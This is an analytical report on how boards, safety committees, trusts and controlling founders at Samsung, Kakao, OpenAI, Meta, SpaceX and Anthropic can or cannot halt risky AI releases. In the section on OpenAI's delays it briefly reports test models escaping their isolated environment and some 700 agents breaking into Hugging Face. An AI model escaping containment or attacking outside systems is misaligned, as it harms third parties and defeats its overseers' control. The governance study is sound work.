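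In November 2026 the committee dealt with a dispute over Lee's own money. His mother was giving him Samsung Electronics shares worth about 2.6 trillion won, and the tax would depend on the share price between 12 September and 12 January. Samsung planned to announce in late January, after that period ended, how it would return a further 55 to 75 trillion won to shareholders. An earlier announcement might have raised the share price and Lee's tax bill. The expected tax was about 1.56 trillion won (박, 2026, *이재용 이해상충 예외없다*), so a 10 percent higher valuation would have cost him roughly 156 billion won more.

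Life Asset Management asked the committee to investigate. Samsung replied that it had set the date before the gift became public and that it usually announced such plans in January. On 24 November the committee concluded that there was no violation or conflict of interest, but it did not publish its reasons, 권 (2026) reported in *삼성 준감위 "주주환원 결정, 준법 위반·이해상충 없어"*. The conclusion may well be right, and the review shows that the committee is willing to examine the chairman's interests, but outsiders can't tell how thorough it was.

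Samsung's compliance committee is unlikely to stop a dangerous model. Its chair said in July 2026 that it was "a compliance body, not a management body" and stayed out of specific business decisions, according to 황's *삼성 준감위장 "정책·기업 운영은 국민 바라보고 해야"* (2026). If releasing a model is legal, the committee would probably leave the decision to Samsung. 황's *삼성준법감시위원회, AI 시대 준법경영 대응 방안 논의* (2026) reports that the committee held a workshop on AI for about 80 people in November, with talks on the misuse of AI tools, access to information and the use of AI in compliance work. None of the talks 황 lists was about whether Samsung's own models were safe to release.

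### Kakao's outside committee

Kakao set up a similar committee in late 2023, though no court had prompted it to. The authorities were then investigating whether Kakao had manipulated the share price of the music company SM Entertainment during a takeover fight. Prosecutors later charged the founder, Kim Beom-su, and a court acquitted him in October 2025. The committee also got its powers from agreements with group companies, and its first chair, Kim So-young, was also a former Supreme Court justice.

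Kakao's committee has one power that looks more useful for AI safety. Besides demanding or carrying out investigations, it can ask for an urgent halt to a decision that risks breaking the rules. This is still only a request and is tied to legal compliance, but it could reach the company before harm is done.

An early dispute showed the limits of the committee's influence. Kakao planned to appoint a technology chief who had made a large profit by selling shares in KakaoBank, an affiliate, soon after it listed. In March 2024 the committee asked Kakao for a plan to deal with the damage such appointments could do to its reputation, but Kakao appointed him anyway.

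### Who dissents in China

When an independent director of a Chinese listed company votes against a proposal, the company must disclose the vote and the director's reasons. Researchers can therefore study individual votes, which companies in most countries keep private. Independent directors in China rarely dissent, as is the case elsewhere.

*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) studied votes from 2004 to 2012, comparing directors on the same board who voted differently on the same proposal. Bad companies may attract certain kinds of directors and also produce more proposals worth opposing, but neither effect can explain why one director objected and a colleague did not.

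Directors with more to lose from a damaged reputation, including younger ones with longer careers ahead, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters eventually gained more board seats elsewhere, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. Their objections improved how companies were run mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators learned of a problem and reacted to it.

*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2016) found that independent directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left. Dissent also clustered in the 60 days before either the chair or the director departed. Many directors apparently spoke up when they no longer owed the chair anything or had little left to lose.

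An earlier version of that paper found that dissenters were more likely than other directors to have left the market for board seats within a year, at an estimated cost of about 10 percent of their annual income. The two findings seem to conflict on whether directors benefit from dissent, but they may describe different periods, since a director could lose income soon after a dispute and later gain from a reputation for honesty. Some dissenters were also about to leave anyway, so their votes may not have caused all of the departures.

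A safety committee member who waits to object until the chief executive who appointed her has left will be too late to stop most of that person's releases, and at a founder-controlled company the founder may never leave.

### The Kangmei ruling

In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou gave Chinese independent directors a strong reason to fear approving too much. Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a founder-controlled drug maker, had overstated its cash by tens of billions of yuan, and the court ordered it to pay investors about 2.46 billion yuan. Five current or former independent directors, whose jobs paid roughly 100,000 yuan a year, were held liable for part of that sum, three for up to 10 percent each (about 246 million yuan) and two for up to 5 percent each. They had not taken part in the fraud, but they had signed false reports.

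Dozens of independent directors at other companies resigned within weeks of the ruling, and many companies looked for insurance to cover those who stayed. The ruling may have made some directors more careful, but a director who resigns before a difficult vote can't vote against it. Kangmei's restructuring covered the investors' claims, so the five directors probably paid little or nothing.

Chinese authorities then made it safer for independent directors to object. Under a 2022 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, an independent director who formally objects to a false statement and explains why is generally not at fault, unless she votes for the document anyway. Rules from 2023 limit most independent directors to three mainland-listed companies and require them to work at least 15 days a year at each.

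The 2023 rules also give independent directors something close to the power to hold up deals between a listed company and its owner. If a deal is large enough to require disclosure, more than half of all the independent directors must agree before it can go to the board, so an owner who controls the rest of the board can't just outvote them. If DeepSeek listed in Shanghai, this rule would apply to its deals with its owner but not to its model releases.

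### Letting other shareholders choose

If directors defer to whoever appointed them, one remedy is to change who appoints them. Bebchuk and Hamdani propose giving minority shareholders, meaning everyone except the controlling owner, a say in electing or keeping some independent directors. This could be a veto over the owner's candidates or the power to choose a few directors themselves. Under the proposal, the owner should not be able to remove these directors alone.

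Several countries have tried giving minority shareholders a say in choosing directors. Listed companies in Italy reserve at least one board seat for a candidate from a list put forward by minority shareholders. In 2014, Britain introduced a separate vote by the other shareholders at companies with a controlling owner, but if they reject a candidate, the owner can usually win a second vote some months later.

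Korea instead limits the owner's votes when shareholders elect members of the audit committee. The largest shareholder and related parties can together vote only 3 percent of the shares, so at Samsung Electronics, Lee's side would have 3 percent instead of up to 15. Samsung's full board also can't reverse what its audit committee decides, so a safety body with the same protections would be much harder to overrule than an ordinary committee.

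The limit applied in September 2026 during a fight for control of the metals company Korea Zinc. Shareholders at the meeting had about 19.4 million votes on changes to the articles, but only 6.2 million counted in the election of an audit committee member. The candidate backed by the chairman, Choi Yun-beom, still won 81.8 percent of those 6.2 million, according to 설 (2026), in *고려아연 감사위원 표 대결서 최윤범 측 승리*. The limit also reduced the votes of Choi's opponents, who held a large block. It gives outside shareholders a say but doesn't require them to elect a critic, and they may simply have preferred Choi's candidate.

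Hamdani also helped develop the main argument against giving outside investors their own directors. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) argues that founders keep control so they can pursue plans whose value outside investors cannot yet see. If the investors' directors could block those plans, founders would lose much of the control they bargained for, and fewer might sell shares to the public.

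The two positions are compatible if minority-backed directors handle only conflicts of interest, such as a sale of the owner's property to the company, and leave business strategy to the founder. Bebchuk and Hamdani envision roughly this arrangement. But it leaves AI safety outside those directors' role, because deciding when to release a model is normally a business decision.

Minority shareholders' interests also differ from those of the people a dangerous model might harm. If a release would double the share price and put most of the risk on the public, investors might choose directors who are more eager to launch than the founder. Changing who elects the directors makes them more independent of the owner but doesn't give them a reason to protect the public.

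### From business disputes to dangerous models

Directors and committees resisted more often, or more successfully, when they owed little to the person in charge, and the clearest example is the Chinese directors whose board chairs had left. The contrast between Samsung's concessions in 2020 and its later refusals suggests that the involvement of a court or regulator also helped. Having a reputation that mattered elsewhere helped too, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one Chinese study. This doesn't prove that copying one of these features would make a safety committee stronger, because a company that accepts a strong committee may already have a more cautious owner.

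An independent director with a business background can judge whether a robot company is a poor investment, but may lack the expertise to judge whether a test of an AI model's ability to help with biological weapons was sound. A governance expert quoted in the Asia Business Daily survey said that audit committees had become established in Korea, while committees on pay and nominations had not, because directors face clear liability for accounting fraud. Audit committees can also rely on accounting standards and outside auditors. Standards for AI safety are less settled, so a safety committee has less to rely on when a chief executive says that the tests exaggerate the danger.

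Clear test results could also make it easier to refuse. The director who opposed the Bear Robotics purchase made a business judgement, and her colleagues could reasonably disagree. If the company had promised in writing beforehand not to release a model that scored above a certain level, a committee member could point to the score, and the argument would be about whether to break that promise.

Timing is a bigger difference between corporate deals and model releases. Publicizing a director's objection after a vote can still help with a bad merger or a doubtful deal, because shareholders can sue, lenders can demand better terms and regulators can investigate. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, people can copy them within hours. The objection might not appear until the next annual report, when it would be too late to recall the model.

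## OpenAI's board, its dismissed chief executive and its safety committee

At a company with a controlling founder, directors who oppose the founder risk losing their seats. In November 2023, no owner could remove the directors of OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT. A nonprofit without shareholders controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. That month they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed within five days to take him back. OpenAI has since given its safety committee the power to halt a release, and the committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice.

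### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside members dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The announcement gave no examples. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

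The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She later testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed board members for a fuller explanation, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", The Standard reported. When Altman asked her by text whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). Two days after the dismissal, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

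Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. It offered to set up a new AI team under Altman and Brockman, with jobs for any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

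### Why legal power was not enough

Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote, but together they could have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no employees.

Many employees owned equity, and OpenAI was preparing to let them sell some of it at a valuation of about $86 billion. At that valuation, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. Buyers would have had little reason to pay that much for a company that was losing its leader and its researchers.

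Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable, since those who quit would have jobs waiting. It also weakened the safety case for refusing to reinstate Altman. If the staff had moved, he could have kept building similar models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no power over him.

The directors had no successor who wanted the job on their terms, and they explained the dismissal so briefly that Altman's supporters could supply their own account of it. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that board members heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

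Money may not have been the staff's main motive. Many employees probably trusted Altman, or thought a board that would not explain itself was reckless. Those views and their equity both gave them reason to side with Altman, so the episode doesn't show how much the equity mattered.

Dismissing Altman was also different from blocking a model's release. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and found that the board had acted within its powers, and had done so because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. The case shows how hard it can be to remove a chief executive. Delaying one release threatens staff and investors far less, so a safety committee might be able to do that even though the board failed to remove Altman.

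### What witnesses said about safety reviews

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. Several people involved in the dismissal testified under oath at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

Murati's testimony was the most relevant to safety bodies. An internal deployment safety board then reviewed new models before release. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided one model did not need this review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

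Murati sent the model through the review anyway, according to tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The two accounts conflict if they are about the same model.

If Murati was right, the chief executive tried to bypass the safety body by telling her it had no say over the model, and failed because she asked the lawyer herself. A company can make such attempts harder by letting the safety body, rather than the executives who want the release, decide which models it reviews.

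Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", according to techyes (2026). She complained that he undermined her and told different people different things. Her complaints offer less obvious support for the view that the dismissal was about dangerous AI, but dishonesty about small matters can still leave a safety body without the facts it needs.

Former directors said the board often learned things late. Toner said the board had found out about ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication over that launch. McCauley said that she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s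 lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the board before it dismissed the chief executive.

Altman denied that he and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". He argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, and said that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and pass that control on to his children after his death. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

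Several witnesses had reasons to take a side. Murati now runs her own AI company, Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the dispute. But their accounts agree that Altman did not reliably tell colleagues and directors what they needed to know.

Musk wanted the court to reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman. In October 2026 the new structure was still in place and Altman was still chief executive.

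### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to agree not to object, and both negotiated conditions before they did.

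Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
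- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair, must have no seat on the company's board.

The third condition is unusually strong because OpenAI's committee can halt a model that has passed every test. If it could act only when a model crossed a threshold, it would depend on whoever set the threshold and ran the tests. The committee has more power than it did in May 2024, when it only made recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

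Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but outside shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan. The Foundation held 26 percent of the shares at the time. If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders need about 90 percent of their own votes (66.7 ÷ 74) to succeed. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Investors could use this power to punish a cautious director, but they could not quickly take over the board.

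The attorneys general enforce the conditions. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Senior executives must be available to meet the two offices at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice of major changes, such as a sale of control. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could, in principle, intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. They would need to learn of it first, and nothing about the content of their meetings with OpenAI is public.

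### One group of people on two boards

The Foundation's power over the company depends on its directors acting differently from the company's directors, but in early September 2026 nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that two directors who joined that July, the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY, took seats on both boards.

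On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The Foundation announced that he had joined the safety committee and become a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment met the condition about six weeks before the deadline, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

Kolter's committee had four members in 2025, and the other three sat on both boards, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). If those three are still members, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano. They have a legal duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but they also attend the company's meetings, where colleagues may be worried about a competitor's launch.

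Not For Private Gain (2026) found that six of OpenAI's ten directors had commercial links to the company or its market. D'Angelo, one of the safety committee's original members, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, valued Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

The Foundation has a financial interest too. Its stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion in 2026, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Even a director who disregarded investors' interests might want faster growth to pay for the Foundation's medical research.

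Christiano's appointment is some evidence that the Foundation will accept an outspoken member. On the day he joined, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15 percent over the next three years. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also has a reputation that doesn't depend on keeping his seat, and having such a reputation made Chinese directors more likely to dissent.

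### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group made up of staff judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release it. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

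That division dates from April 2025, six months before the restructuring. The framework therefore treats the committee mainly as a reviewer, while the conditions from Delaware and California let the committee stop a release itself. The conditions are the more reliable guide to its powers, because the attorneys general can enforce them. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) also describes the committee as having the final say on releases.

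In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first. It does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities, and it mostly covers models OpenAI releases to the public rather than those it uses internally. Yet this weaker policy is the one OpenAI can be fined for breaking under California's SB 53.

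The older framework also lacked safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI had planned to add them before it built such a model. In August 2026 it found that its Astra model might be able to carry out cyberattacks at that level, and began rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also paused some of Astra's training and testing until it could move the work to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model soon afterwards. It is unclear what part the committee played in the pause.

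### Two delays and a break-in

At the trial in May 2026, Kolter discussed the committee's decisions, about which he had previously been silent. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he testified, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. Other releases were late because the committee had asked for more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

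The committee is known to have delayed releases, but no one can show that any safety body at the Chinese and Korean companies has done so. Kolter did not name the models in that passage, and neither the reasons for the delays nor their length is public. A week's wait for a missing test would be much weaker evidence of the committee's power than a three-month delay that lost OpenAI a lead over a competitor. Because the delays met no resistance, that power has also not been tested against a chief executive who refuses to wait. OpenAI's chief executive may have accepted the delays because they did OpenAI little harm, or because he knew the committee could insist.

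The most serious known safety failure at OpenAI happened before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

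The committee's power to halt releases offered no protection here, because nobody was trying to release anything. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked questions earlier, but only if somebody had told it about the warning signs. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

The Not For Private Gain campaign doubts that the committee is equipped for such work. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a body that is supposed to be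 able to stop the company.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report that it broke up its catastrophic-risk team in July, and says the team still exists.

The campaign's September review of 20 OpenAI undertakings rated five as met, eight as presumably met, three as possibly broken, and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The three possibly broken undertakings were to put the mission first in safety decisions, give the Foundation enough staff, and have a majority of independent directors. The reviewers mostly used "presumably met" for undertakings that outsiders cannot check. They are long-standing critics of OpenAI, but they gave it credit for the two delays. Christiano's appointment soon resolved their complaint about a second separate director, but not their complaint about staff.

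### The five questions before and after 2025

| | Before the restructuring | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects and removes the directors? | The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors and control the business | The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors and appoint the company's board; shareholders can remove a few company directors a year |
| Who appoints the safety body? | Management runs the deployment safety board; from 2024 the board also has a safety committee | The Foundation's board, but the chair can't be a director of the company |
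| Can it impose a hold? | The committee only advises at first, then gains power to delay releases in September 2024 | Yes, even if a model passes OpenAI's own thresholds |
| Who can override it? | The full board | Not fully public; the Foundation's board could probably change the members |
| Does anyone outside enforce its decisions? | The attorneys general, under general charity law | The attorneys general, under specific written conditions |

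OpenAI's answers to the second, third and fifth questions have improved a good deal. On the first, it now has shareholders with some power over its directors. The fourth is still the hardest to answer, because the document that defines the committee's powers and the contract that gives it a right of approval are private, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce a hold or an override. Outside assessors now work inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes, but they don't decide on releases.

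A stock exchange listing could change some of these answers. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The Foundation must approve any new class of shares that could elect directors. An analyst should check the prospectus to see whether the Foundation's appointment powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

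### What a controlling founder would change

If DeepSeek's directors dismissed Liang Wenfeng, he could use his own votes to replace them, without needing a letter from the staff. OpenAI's directors were able to remove their chief executive because no shareholder had the votes to reverse the decision. They lost because the company could not function without people who disagreed with them.

Spreading out the votes, or giving them to a nonprofit or to a trust such as Anthropic's, therefore solves only part of the problem. An analyst should also ask who could cripple the company by leaving, which may be researchers with valuable shares, the supplier of its computing power or an investor whose next payment it needs. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that leading American AI companies end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal structure.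 The two delays at OpenAI are weak evidence against the strongest version of that claim, because a committee delayed products that the company presumably wanted to sell. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew what OpenAI gave up by waiting.

A board that expects a conflict with its chief executive can find a successor who wants the job and agree in advance with the main investors on when it may stop a release. It can also publish a risk limit, so that it can explain its decision to staff by citing a test result rather than making a vague remark about candour. OpenAI's directors did little of this before they dismissed Altman in 2023, perhaps because they feared he would hear about it.

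Staff pressure could also help a safety committee. At a company whose founder has 99 percent of the votes, researchers who refuse to work on an unsafe release may be the only people able to stop it. But if they own shares and the company is about to go public, they may be as eager to launch as the founder.

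## Founder control at US firms and the argument that it can serve safety

Founders control several of OpenAI's American competitors, though not OpenAI itself. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Google's two founders together control its parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave its founders a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters when it listed in November 2026, although a trust elects most of its directors. Some people see founder control as a safeguard because investors can't dismiss a founder who loses money by being careful.

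### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, and owns nearly all of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He has 61 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the shares, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Share counts that Meta (2026) filed after its May meeting give the same figure. The 342 million Class B shares at the meeting carried 3.42 billion of about 5.62 billion votes, so Zuckerberg could have won any vote that day even if every other shareholder had opposed him.

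The proposal asks Meta to publish separate results for each class of shares, because the combined results don't show what outside shareholders want. Suppose everyone votes, Zuckerberg opposes a proposal, and it gets 30 percent of the vote. It loses heavily, even though the other shareholders hold only 39 percent of the votes and more than three-quarters of those votes supported it.

At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held slightly more than half of the votes in 2025, based on the company's annual reports. Neither has a majority alone. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, owns too few shares to protect his position. If Page and Brin agreed, they could therefore stop a release that Pichai wanted, or replace directors who were holding up a release that the two founders wanted. Both sit on the board, unlike Samsung's chairman.

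Elon Musk held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes before its stock market offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, says his Class B shares alone let him elect a majority of the board. He can also elect the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the combined votes.

A controlling founder can usually keep his job by choosing friendly directors. At SpaceX, only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, so the board could not dismiss him even if every director opposed him. Lucian Bebchuk, whose work with Hamdani explains why independent directors defer to controlling owners, called the provision "not common", since boards normally keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

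These companies' published safety policies do little to change who decides. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gives the release decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company cannot generally release a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability until an internal governance body accepts a safety case for it. This is the strictest of the three procedures, because a disagreement delays the release, but the company appoints the body. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns an owner to each major risk but does not name the person who makes the final decision. Musk could presumably make it himself, since he holds 85 percent of the votes and no board can remove him from his job.

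### Anthropic's two sources of control

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. It listed on Nasdaq at $83 a share, and the offering closed on 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among them |
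| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the directors |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Class F is a single share that new shares can't dilute. It disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

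Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together the seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, judging by the 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent, that Anthropic put into a charitable fund. At least a third of all shares are Class N, which carry no votes, so the founders' Class A shares would bring them to at least 57 percent of the general vote if they all voted the same way. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them together with about 2 percent of the company's value and still 50.1 percent of the general vote.

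No founder has this power alone. Any four of the seven can decide how the Class F share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders can decide a question only when the founders are deadlocked. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, need two more founders to control the share.

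Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic set up the trust because a public benefit corporation's directors may consider the public interest but don't have to answer to the public. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, as Schuett and colleagues recommend for an ethics board. They serve one-year terms, like the professor on Kestrel's committee, but their fellow trustees, rather than the founders, decide whether to renew them.

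### Who could stop Anthropic's chief executive

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on severe risks, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, then informed the board and the trust. If staff thought a new model was dangerous and Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to release it, he would be one of the two people deciding. Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, in 2024. Kaplan has the same vote as Amodei in the founders' company, so he could probably refuse more easily than an ordinary employee, but he is hardly an outsider. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so an analyst would need to check who decides under the latest version.

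If Kaplan agreed with Amodei, the board could still stop the release. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three to impose a hold or dismiss Amodei as chief executive. The founders could not use the general vote to remove those four. If the four sided with Amodei, the trust could replace them.

The trust cannot order a hold. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic says in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company through the directors they choose and the advice they give. They do get advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to the pre-listing charter described in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

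One vacancy or one change of mind is enough to cost the trust its four-to-three majority. One of its four seats was empty in early October 2026. The other six directors could have split three to three, and the chief executive would then have had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. An analyst should check whether the charter adopted at the listing kept that tie-breaking rule. Zinner also notes that one of the four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval came from the founders, they could keep a critic out of the seat that gives the trust its majority.

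The trustees would also have to recognise a dangerous model. In October they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. All four are used to weighing evidence, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trust could compensate by electing directors who know AI safety.

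### Changing the trust's powers

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original rules for changing the trust. The trustees and shareholders could amend it together, and a supermajority of shareholders could do so without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

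The new share classes changed who would cast those votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees together to overrule the trust in a formal vote. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023 and could only threaten to leave.

Anthropic's answer to the first of the five questions is better than Meta's or SpaceX's, but nobody can say by how much until the exact thresholds are clear. In early October, loops reported that the agreement governing the trust was still private, as was a separate voting agreement that may affect how the trust chooses directors. The exhibits to the final prospectus are the first place to look for both.

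### The case for a founder nobody can remove

Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $1 billion in lost profit. Without the delay, there is a 2 percent chance of an accident that would cost the company $20 billion and the public $200 billion. The delay would save the company only $0.4 billion in expected losses, so investors who care only about their returns would vote against it. But it would also save the public $4 billion in expected losses, so the total benefit is well above the $1 billion cost. A founder who controls the votes can order the delay, and investors can't replace her for doing so.

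She might be right to delay the release even for the investors' sake. If the chance of an accident were 10 percent, the company's own expected loss would be $2 billion, twice the cost of waiting. But the investors would have to trust her estimate, because they haven't run the tests and the company may not want to publish the results. Goshen and Hamdani's defence of founder control applies well here, because a prevented accident is among the hardest of a company's achievements for outsiders to see.

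Control can also make a founder's promises more believable. If a company with scattered shareholders promises to stop at a certain level of risk, an unhappy majority can elect directors who will drop the promise. Zuckerberg or Musk could keep such a promise for as long as he wanted. An industry-wide slowdown would also be simpler to negotiate with a few people who can commit their companies than with boards that fear their investors. And a founder with control can protect the safety committee from shareholders who think it is slowing the company down.

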